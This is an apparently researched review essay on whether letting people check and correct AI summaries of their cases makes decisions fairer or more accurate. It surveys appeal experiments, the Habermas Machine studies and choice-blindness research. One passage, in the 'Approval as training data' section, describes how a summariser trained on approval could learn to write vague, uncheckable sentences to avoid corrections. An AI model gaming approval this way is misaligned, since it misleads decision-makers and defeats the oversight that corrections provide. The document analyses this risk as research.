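In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 people in Germany about three public decisions: whether an Afghan asylum seeker could move to a reception centre near his sister, who should get a daycare place, and who should be admitted to a master's course. As in earlier research, people thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones.

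Henning and Langenbach studied reasons instead of hearings. Participants saw either no reasons for the decision, a statement that it followed the "applicable regulations", the general criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to the person's own case. The individual explanation made the decision seem fairer than the general criteria did. It also improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which a hearing had not done in the American experiments, and in some cases it nearly closed the gap between them. This fits the idea that people suspect a machine of not looking properly at the individual. An accurate summary of someone's case might ease the same suspicion, but the reasons in this study came with the decision, when it was too late to correct anything.

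### Appeals that seem fairer and appeals that don't

The results of experiments on appeals conflict more than the results of experiments on hearings. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an AI. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could object and add information, and the same system would then reconsider. A third group read that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to decide again from the information already in the application.

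Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no difference between being able to add to the record and getting a fresh human decision, which is mildly encouraging for a party check. However, each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The answers to individual questions are less encouraging. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence over the result:

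| | Voice | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

People thought that Kim had more of a voice with an appeal than without one, but on average they still disagreed that Kim had a voice. Appeals had by far their largest effect on a question about whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. That question was one of seven that made up the overall score for procedural fairness, so the score probably overstates how much fairer appeals made the process seem.

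The same experiment varied whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the AI was unsure. The analysis favoured the conclusion that this had no effect on perceived fairness. Participants may have seen the decision as the AI's either way. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including some who had read that a human already oversaw the process. For a party check, telling the party that a person is involved may not be enough. The party may need to know that the person who decides will read the correction.

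Chuan, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also studied a loan system that turned people down. They found that people rated both the procedure and the information as fairer when they had the opportunity to appeal. The second effect is odd, because applicants don't learn why the AI rejected them by being able to appeal. People who like one part of a process may rate the other parts higher too, which could mislead researchers who use such ratings to find out which part worked.

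An earlier experiment on social media had a different result. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, tested whether several forms of appeal improved people's experience when an automated system made a content moderation decision against them. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer. *AppealMod* (2023), a project on appeals to online moderators, describes what is apparently the same experiment and notes that people who had space to explain themselves used it to defend their behaviour, add context and question the platform's policies.

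The difference may be because participants had no reason to distrust an imaginary bank. When the story said that someone would reconsider Kim's application, they presumably believed it. But people have years of experience with social media companies, and *AppealMod* quotes users who describe appealing as "speaking into a void". The quotation in the title of Vaccaro and colleagues' study suggests a similar attitude. If people expect an organisation to ignore their appeal, the appeal is close to pseudo-voice, even if the organisation reads it.

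People may also have been objecting to different things. A loan applicant can hope that extra information will change the result, but someone who thinks a platform's rule is wrong gains little when another reviewer applies the same rule. A party check is limited in the same way, since it may satisfy a subcontractor that complains the AI misreported its argument, but not one that thinks contracts should never require written orders.

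The comparison group may also matter. The participants who read that Kim could not appeal also read that the bank refused appeals to save time. As in the cardboard-box contest, part of the apparent benefit of having a say may come from annoyance at the refusal. All three explanations are plausible, but testing them would require an experiment that offered the same appeal from a trusted and a distrusted organisation.

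Another study shows that people's ratings of a review procedure depend on what they can compare it with. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) showed each participant several ways to review an algorithm's decision. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought the fairest was the one that let them add new information, because it gave them a voice. Kim's readers saw only one procedure each and rated the two kinds of appeal about equally. A party who has never seen a better system might therefore be content with a plain "confirm" button, but less content after using a system with room for comments. Lyons and colleagues also found that when people had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it. A party check that delays a benefit payment by a month could therefore easily lose people's goodwill.

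### Getting the result one wanted

People tend to think a process is fair when it gives them what they want. Yurrita and colleagues tried to limit this effect by asking about a fictional applicant instead of telling participants that the bank had rejected them. But John and Kim, the fictional people in the two experiments, always get an unfavorable decision, so neither experiment can show how much the outcome affects how fair people think the process is.

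Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured how strong this tendency is. Each of their 929 German participants believed that they and 40 other people were testing an AI that would hand out work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places according to everyone's preferences. In fact, neither the AI nor the other people existed. Each participant got what they had asked for in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

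The result predicted perceived fairness better than anything else in the experiment, and also best predicted how far people trusted the AI, accepted its decision and wanted to use it again. People who got their choice even thought the procedure was fairer, although it had not changed.

The researchers also varied how much the AI explained. Some participants saw an empty screen, some a short account of the factors involved, and some a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network. The explanations made no difference to perceived fairness. Older research on human decision-makers suggests that procedure matters most to people who lose, but the explanations had no more effect on participants who lost than on those who won.

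The comparison between result and procedure is somewhat uneven. Each participant experienced both good and bad results, and almost certainly noticed the contrast, but saw only one kind of explanation. The short explanation also listed the factors without saying how they applied to the participant, and in the German survey general criteria had less effect than individual reasons. Most importantly, Esch and colleagues did not test an appeal or a chance to correct anything, so their experiment can't show that winning matters more than having a say. The cardboard-box contest, in which winning did matter more, is better evidence on that point.

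This complicates the evaluation of a party check. If the check helps more people win, fairness ratings will rise, and the rise may have nothing to do with how people felt about the check. Comparing only the losers doesn't fully solve this, because people who lose after correcting their summaries may have weaker cases than those who lose without that chance. A simpler solution is to assign the check at random and ask parties about fairness before they learn the result, as the researchers did with some of the accused students in the trial experiments.

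### An appeal is not a chance to correct the summary

A party check cannot replace an appeal, or the reverse, because the check changes what the decision-maker reads and an appeal is a request for a new decision. If the AI summary wrongly states that the subcontractor never had the contractor's approval, a second arbitrator who works from the same summary may repeat the first one's mistake. Kim's new human reviewer would likewise decide from the information already in the application. If the summary is accurate but the arbitrator misapplies the contract, the party check has nothing to correct and the subcontractor needs an appeal.

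Some of the findings probably still apply. The hiring experiment implies that parties may want a check even when the summaries are good, so demand for one is a poor measure of how often the AI makes mistakes. For the same reason, parties may still care whether they can see the summary after an institution improves its summariser. The loan experiment implies that being able to add information won't necessarily make parties feel heard.

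Wang and colleagues also cite two relevant findings from research on forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2018 they found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it, even when the adjustment is too small to improve the forecast much. A party check both exposes the AI's mistakes and offers control over them. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, and the forecasting research studied people who were using an algorithm, not people whose cases it was describing.

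The 2018 finding is also a warning that people may be satisfied with control that achieves very little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own proposal, since someone could make an AI judge look fair by designing long hearings that never change the outcome. Their experiments show that this might work, because participants thought the process with a hearing was fairer even though John lost either way.

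## Experiments in which people criticise an AI's account of their views

In the robot-court stories, John never saw what the algorithm had taken from his testimony. Other researchers have shown people an AI's account of their views and let them object to it. The most detailed evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree about politics find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

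### From opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied the system with 5,734 adults in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

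1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 "group statements" that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to see.
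5. The members rate and rank those statements, and their real votes decide which one wins.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the group ranks these too.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

The Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted votes, and again from the real ones, by comparing statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because different majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory, and picks the statement with the strongest chains to its rivals. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful because a language model asked for 16 drafts will probably produce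 several similar ones.

The critique step is close to a party check, since people read what an AI made of their words, object in writing and get a new version. But a group statement differs from a summary of one person's case. It has to suit five people, so someone may dislike it because it reports the other four's views faithfully. One of the main rating questions was whether the person agreed with the statement, which is different from whether it represented their view accurately. Nobody's money or liberty depended on the text, either.

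### What the critiques improved

In three sets of experiments with 1,692 people in total, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. If the critiques had made no difference, each figure should have been about 50 percent. Participants in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, also preferred the revised statements.

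These figures may partly reflect effort justification, the tendency to value things more after working for them, because the revised statement always came after people had put more work into the discussion. To rule this out, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked new statements, some from a version of the system that had received the critiques and some from a version that had not. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques. After the researchers controlled for length, the estimated advantage was 0.34 on the scale of their statistical model, with a standard error of 0.12. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and so is effort, because people had done the same work before seeing either kind of statement.

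Everyone in this experiment could criticise the summary, and only the effect of their critiques on the text varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the critiques contained something useful and that the system could use it. It can't show whether people think a process is fairer when they can criticise a summary, because everyone could. In the cardboard-box contest, by contrast, only some students had a say, and nothing they wrote could affect the result.

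The participants had also agreed to take part in a discussion with an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The experiments may therefore have missed people like these, whom a benefits office would have to include.

### Why the people who object may gain the most

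Tessler and colleagues also measured how far the statements reflected the minority in each group. They used a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they converted one sentence that accepted the proposal and one that rejected it, and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and group statement then has a position along that line. The researchers worked out which mixture of the two camps' positions best reproduced the position of the group statement:

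position of statement ≈ *w* × (minority position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority position)

In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of the members on average. In the first statements, *w* was 0.29, exactly in proportion. In the revised statements, it was 0.36. If the majority stands at 0 on the line and the minority at 100, the critiques moved the average statement from 29 to 36.

The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority has more to criticise, and the revision answers those criticisms. Suppose four people want to lower the voting age and one does not. The first statement supports lowering it and briefly mentions a worry about maturity. The four write that it is a good summary, and only the fifth asks for a revision, in a paragraph on why the worry deserves more space.

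By this measure, the first statements already represented the minority in proportion to its size. The statements revised after critiques gave it more weight than that, and people preferred them. Whether the revisions were less faithful depends on the standard. Dissenters may need the extra weight before they can accept a statement of common ground, and Tessler and colleagues present the result as protection against a tyrannical majority. Even with the extra weight, support grew more often for the majority's side (in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with a disagreement) than for the minority's (in 20 to 26 percent).

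The measure is also rough. The position of a person's written opinion accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. The measure captures only which side a text favours.

An arbitration has two parties, so representing views in proportion to headcount makes no sense there, but the summary can still become biased if only one side really checks it. If the subcontractor objects to six sentences and the contractor just presses "confirm", the revised summary will shift in the subcontractor's favour even if the first draft was balanced. Whoever revises the summary needs to compare each objection with the submissions, because the number of objections is a poor guide to how bad the draft was.

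### Checking an account of oneself

Other studies have asked each person to judge an AI's account of that person's views alone. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to collect values that could guide the training of AI models. They asked 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed each person. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person looks for when making such a choice. The person could edit the card until satisfied.

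Almost all participants (97 percent) arrived at a values card, and 89.1 percent felt well represented by the process. The values cards did better than pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short comments. But the two differ in many ways besides editing, such as the personal interview and detailed text that the values cards involve. No group in the study received cards they couldn't change, so the study can't show how much of the approval came from being able to make changes.

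A values card also differs from what the person first said, because the interview deliberately moves people from slogans such as "Abortion is murder" to more personal considerations. People whose first answers were ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the interview identifies what people really care about. They may be right, but the result would look the same if people readily accepted any thoughtful description of themselves. Only a test with deliberate mistakes in the cards could distinguish between these explanations.

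Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had a more useful comparison group in *Conversations at Scale*. An AI interviewed people about subjects such as what gives their life meaning and how they vote, and asked them to rate how well the content of the interview captured their views. Other people, chosen at random, typed their answers into ordinary text boxes and rated the accuracy of their own text. Their ratings give a baseline for how satisfied people are with an account they wrote themselves, without AI.

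People rated the interviews highly. On the meaning of life, they wrote 142 percent more words in the interviews than in text boxes, and sociologists who read both thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views. People may therefore have rated the interviews highly because they had said more, rather than because the AI summarised them well. The random comparison was between two ways of collecting views, so it doesn't isolate the effect of correcting an AI's account of them.

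Some popular measures are even less related to fidelity. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and the conversation as relaxed and pleasant. An AI could earn these ratings without understanding the respondents. According to the website Guided Surveys, 96.96 percent of the 1,250 people in a pilot of Anthropic's AI interviewer felt that the conversation had accurately captured their thoughts. If that second-hand figure is right, a party check could raise it only slightly, however many errors it fixed.

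People don't always welcome more interaction. In an experiment described in NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, people rated a survey slightly lower when an AI asked them follow-up questions, and more of them quit before finishing. The questions didn't improve the answers people gave on mobile phones. Checking an AI's account of their views also takes people time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back.

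In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted with an AI, which then produced charts of their interests and values. They compared its assessment of their values with their answers to a standard questionnaire. Where the two differed, the researchers asked whether the AI's assessment was wrong or revealed something the participants had missed.

The same question could arise in a disability claim. A claimant may say that she copes well at home and then describe a morning that suggests otherwise. A summary that stresses the difficult morning may describe her situation more accurately but misreport how she sees herself. If she deletes that part, the record will reflect her opinion better, but the official may reach a worse decision.

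### Approval as training data

DeepMind also used participants' approval to train the Habermas Machine. The model that writes drafts learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and from the opinions and critiques behind them. The model that predicts votes learned from those participants' rankings.

To use a ranking, the researchers first split it into pairs. Someone who ranks four statements has made six comparisons, such as A over B and A over C. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every statement a score *r* for each person, so that

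probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and about 73 percent if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The model can then score a new draft for a new person, using only that person's opinion, before anyone has read it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit this simulated vote with most of the system's success in writing statements that people endorse, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a review by many of the same researchers.

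This training rewards faithful statements only to the extent that people prefer them. Often they will, but people can also find little to criticise in a statement that says very little. The 2026 review warns that using the method on large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Klingefjord and colleagues found this problem in an earlier project that used pol.is to choose principles for an AI by how widely people agreed with them. One principle was that the AI should choose the response with "the most good qualities".

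An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a party check. Suppose an AI is 80 percent sure that the subcontractor's argument rests on an oral order of 3 March. If the AI writes this, the subcontractor will approve the sentence 95 percent of the time if it is right and 20 percent of the time if it is wrong, so the expected approval is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 80 percent. The AI could instead write, "The subcontractor argues that it had proper authority for the extra work." That is true either way. If the subcontractor approves it 90 percent of the time, a system that maximises approval will write the vague sentence unless it is more than about 93 percent sure of the specific one. The arbitrator would be better off with the specific sentence and an occasional correction.

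In principle, letting people check an AI's account of their case makes it safer for the system to write specific sentences, because they can correct the wrong ones. But if the developer counts every correction as a failure when training the next version, the system will learn to write vague sentences that nobody bothers to correct.

Blandness is a risk, but so far it has not been found in the Habermas Machine's statements. They were longer than those of human mediators, and outside readers found them more informative. Asking people to rank several statements may have helped, because people would have to prefer a bland statement to the others for it to win, whereas they might press a "confirm" button simply because they had no complaint.

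One remedy is to reward something besides approval. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a score that adds points for covering each cluster of opinions and subtracts them for leaving out important critiques. Participants could also flag any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round. The paper presents this design without experimental results.

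Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 review that people could see how the system expects them to vote and correct its wrong guesses. This would let the people affected check the system's model of them. It could matter most for people who write in non-standard English, since language models may predict their preferences less accurately.

### Approval and fidelity

One part of the Habermas Machine research compares how group members and outsiders judged statements summarising the group's opinions. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote statements, with a bonus promised for each one the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Separately, 155 outsiders rated both kinds of statement. They found the AI's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but detected no difference in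 how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

The group members may have noticed something the outsiders missed, or they may just have preferred better writing, so their preference can't replace an independent judgement of fidelity. This comparison also had no critique round, so it doesn't show whether outsiders judge a statement to be more faithful after critiques.

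Reading a summary can also change what people think. After two-thirds of the discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set of experiments. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. If the subcontractor reads a fluent summary and comes to believe that it had always argued this, it will sincerely confirm the summary even though it does not match its submission. Researchers therefore need a record of what the party thought before it saw the summary.

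| Study | What people judged | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, main experiments | Which group statement they preferred | Statements before and after critiques |
| Tessler and colleagues, further experiment | How they ranked new group statements | Statements written with and without the critiques |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Whether their values expressed what they cared about | Values cards and pol.is |
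| Geiecke and Jaravel | How well the content captured their views | AI interviews and people's own typed answers |

Computers can do some of the independent checking. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits a summary into simple statements and uses a model to estimate how likely each source document is to support each statement. It averages these estimates to get a coverage figure for each side. Most of the thirteen language models tested over-represented some viewpoints, though all thirteen are now old.

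This score measures balance and can miss invented statements. Suppose a summary contains four statements, and their average coverage is 0.50 for the subcontractor's documents and 0.30 for the contractor's. If the AI adds a fifth statement that no document supports, the averages fall to 0.40 and 0.24. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, so the invented statement makes the summary look fairer.

An older kind of score measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked six people to judge summaries of political tweets and found that such scores did not reflect which summaries the six thought were unfair, so a careful reader still has to compare the summary with the submission.

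### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people who can correct an AI's summary of their case with people who see the same summary and can't, and then checks the decision. An experiment that did so would need four groups:

| | No chance to respond | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary hidden** | A. The party submits its case and waits | B. The party can add comments without seeing the summary |
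| **Summary shown** | C. The party can only read the summary | D. The party can read and correct the summary |

The experiment needs group B to separate the effect of correcting a summary from the effect of having another chance to argue. If B's comments improve decisions as much as D's corrections do, there is little need to show people the summary. The extra benefit of seeing the summary when responding is (D − C) − (B − A). For example, if a chance to respond raises fairness ratings by 0.3 points when the summary is hidden and by 0.5 when it is shown, the extra benefit is 0.2 points.

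The researchers need cases in which they know what happened. Pairs of participants could act out a dispute like the $40,000 claim online while a computer logs every message, and the log would show whether the supervisor gave the order. Both sides would then write submissions, with a bonus for the winner, so that they have a reason to slant their accounts, as real parties do. An AI would summarise the submissions, and another participant would decide the dispute from the summaries alone.

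Each outcome needs its own measure. To measure fidelity, raters who don't know which group a case belongs to would compare the summary with the submission and with a list of main points that the party wrote before seeing anything. They would also sort the edits into repaired errors, new arguments and attempts to settle a disputed fact. To measure decision accuracy, the researchers would compare each ruling with that of experienced arbitrators who had read the full log. To measure perceived fairness, they would question the parties before and after the ruling.

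The researchers could also send two versions of each case in group D to different decision-makers, one with the corrections and one without. Only the ruling on the corrected version would count, so everyone's corrections would be considered in the real decision. Any consistent difference between the two sets of rulings would come from the corrections, because the parties and the facts would be the same.

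Testing accuracy would take more people than testing fairness. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct rulings from 70 to 75 percent, researchers would need about 1,250 cases in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.29-point difference in fairness ratings, about what a hearing added in the robot-court experiments, they would need about 420 people per group, assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. This may be one reason many more studies measure fairness than accuracy.

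## Tests of whether people notice errors about themselves

An experiment like that might find that corrections barely improve decisions, but only because people overlook the errors. The subcontractor would probably object to "the contractor never approved" at once, but it might miss a wrong date, or a concession it never made, in the middle of a fluent paragraph. Psychologists have studied this by secretly changing people's recorded answers and asking them to explain the altered answers. They call failure to notice the change "choice blindness."

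In the first such experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that people missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87 percent. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reports that they noticed 26 percent of the swaps rather than 13, apparently because it also counts suspicions that people raised later. Some participants praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Yet when the researchers described the trick, most people were confident that they would have noticed it. A party's assurance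 that it has checked a summary carefully is therefore weak evidence that the summary is right.

### Opinions people had just written down

Few people care much which stranger's face they prefer, so some of the same researchers went on to test opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One version of the form said that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden. When people turned over the first page on their clipboard, a lightly glued slip with the original statements came off and uncovered a new set, some of them reversed. Someone who had completely agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have completely agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then asked each person to read aloud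 and explain three answers, two of which were now next to reversed statements.

Participants noticed 47 percent of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only when questioned afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier. They did have opinions on these questions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked a 1 or a 9.

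Those who did notice blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Parties may do the same. If the subcontractor thinks a mistake in the summary comes from its own unclear writing, it may fix the sentence without reporting a fault in the AI system. An institution that counts complaints would then underestimate how often its summariser gets things wrong.

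*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. People were asked how they intended to vote and where they stood on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. These participants explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22 percent of them. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them, and 92 percent accepted a total that contradicted their stated voting intention or their original answers.

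Afterwards, 48 percent were open to voting for either side. That includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after, so about a third of the group changed position. A similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had a different result. In its first experiment, 56 people noticed 40 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and nobody who started with a preferred presidential candidate changed their mind. People can evidently miss errors in a record of their opinions and still act on their original opinions.

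When opinions do change, the change can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers on political issues, then asked the questions again later in the session and a week afterwards. People corrected only about half of the alterations, and a week later their opinions were still closer to the false answers. The shift was much larger among people who had given arguments for the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. It would therefore be risky to ask the subcontractor to expand on the AI's sentences before checking them.

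### Witnesses rereading their own statements

People can easily forget a mark they made on a scale. A witness statement is closer to what a party submits, since witnesses write it in their own words. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed participants, nearly all students, a short film of a man attacking a woman at a bus stop. Participants typed and printed an account of it. An experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the file so that, for example, the man now pushed the woman to the ground. Later, participants read the altered statement and answered questions about ten details, including the changed ones.

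In three experiments with different delays, participants noticed 74 percent of the changes after less than half an hour, 75 percent after two days and 37 percent after a month. Part of that drop comes from a detail that the researchers used only in the last experiment, and hardly anyone noticed when it was changed. For the three details common to all the experiments, participants noticed about 76, 70 and 47 percent of the changes, which is still a large decline. They rarely challenged details that nobody had changed. Almost everything they had originally written about the altered details was correct, so the changes they missed were usually to answers they had once got right.

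In *Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis*, Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues (2016) sent 90 people on a 15-minute walk around a university building, told some of them to steal an envelope, and had them all write an alibi. About three days later, an experimenter read six of each person's statements back to them and asked a question about each one. The researchers had altered three of the statements, for example by changing brown hair to blonde. People noticed 9 percent of the changes at the time, and nobody noticed all three.

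The difference is probably partly because the film witnesses read their statements, while the alibi writers heard theirs. Sagana and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson that compared reading with listening. The experimenter made six changes while transcribing people's accounts of a mock crime, then told them to look for mistakes. Those who read the transcript aloud found 72 percent of the changes, and those who listened to it found 15 percent.

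| Experiment | How people met the altered text | Noticed at the time | Total after further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagana and colleagues | Read it within half an hour | 74% | 89% |
| The same | Read it after two days | 75% | 88% |
| The same | Read it after a month | 37% | 54% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Heard it after about three days | 9% | 31% |
| Christianson and colleagues | Read it, looking for errors | 72% | – |
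| The same | Heard it, looking for errors | 15% | – |

The 2007 experiment is the closest of these to a real party check, because people knew they were looking for errors. They still missed more than a quarter of them. A benefits office that reads a summary to a claimant over the telephone and asks "Is that right?" should expect claimants to often say "yes" when the summary contains errors.

People may also be worse at catching some kinds of error. The alibi writers noticed only one of 20 changes to times. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for a dispute about what a supervisor said on 3 March. Only 10 of the 270 changes in that experiment removed a detail, too few to show whether people notice omissions. Omissions are probably harder to spot, since nothing on the page looks wrong. If the summary leaves out the signed timesheets, the subcontractor has to think of them unprompted.

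### How a missed error can change what people remember

An error that a person misses stays in the record and may also alter their memory. Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, showed students a slideshow of a theft and asked ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, with answers on 15-point scales. The students later saw their answers again, three of which had been moved by four points, and then retook the test. When they changed one of these three answers, they moved towards the false version 81.5 percent of the time. Their other answers were equally likely to move in either direction. The average shift towards the false version was only about one of the four points.

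In a second experiment, published by Cochran and colleagues in 2016, people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. The researchers then showed some of them a different photograph and presented it as their choice. Of those who missed the swap, 54 percent changed their answer when they saw the line-up again, compared with 13 percent of those who noticed. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) reports that 57 percent of those changes were to the planted face, when random switching among the other five would have produced about 20 percent. This doesn't prove that noticing protects memory, because people with a hazy memory of the thief might be more likely both to miss the swap and to change their answer.

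Stille and colleagues ran an experiment with a film of a kidnapping. Their 54 volunteers missed 39 percent of the altered answers. In 68 percent of the missed cases, the volunteer's later answer had moved towards the false version. The researchers counted "don't know" as a move, however, so some of these people had only become unsure. When volunteers corrected an altered answer, 64 percent of the new marks were on the false side of their original answer, although an answer that began near the end of the scale had little room to move the other way.

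This could mislead an arbitrator. Suppose the summary dates the supervisor's instruction to 13 March, and the foreman reads and confirms it. If the foreman then says "13 March" at the hearing, the arbitrator may treat the testimony as independent support for the summary, even though the foreman learned the date from it.

### Why vague descriptions pass

The researchers in these experiments replaced one definite answer with another. A summary can also be so general that it contains no specific error to notice, as Bertram Forer showed in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. Everyone received the same text, most of which came from an astrology book, with lines such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at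 about 4.3 out of 5.

Psychologists have repeated this demonstration many times. In 1974, C. R. Snyder gave people the same horoscope and found that those who believed it was based on their exact date of birth thought it fitted them better. An AI summary has a similar advantage because the party knows the system has read their file.

A precise sentence is easier to reject because it makes more claims. "The supervisor ordered the rerouting orally on 3 March" could be wrong about the person, the instruction, the manner or the date. If an AI has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each of these right, the whole sentence has only an 81 percent chance of being right. The vague claim of "proper authority" in the earlier example would fit nearly any subcontractor, and readers fill in the missing details. This subcontractor would think of the supervisor's instruction, but the arbitrator may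 not know there was one.

A party's approval of a summary is better evidence that it is accurate if the party would have rejected a summary of someone else's case. An institution could test this by showing parties several summaries of similar disputes, with the names removed, and asking which one is theirs. Forer's students could not have identified their own personality sketches this way, because they had all received the same one.

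People also judge a description by whether it suits them. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, studied how people rated reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their paper, even after the researchers controlled for review length and quality. In a separate randomised experiment, the researchers padded some reviews without adding information, and people rated the longer versions as better. A subcontractor could likewise approve an inaccurate summary because it is long and makes their case sound strong.

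Wording can also affect whether people accept false feedback about themselves. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers gave people false feedback about their survey answers, which made them see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. The researchers had presented this openness as a good thing, and suggest the result might have been different if they had called the same people "wishy-washy".

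### Editing a draft that an AI wrote

Most of this research is older than AI summaries, and people may read an AI's text differently from a record of their own answers. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, gave people ten Wikipedia article summaries written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked them to adapt the summaries for children or busy managers. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, which was too little time even to read everything. They excluded another 16 who left the first summary unchanged, so 30 people remained.

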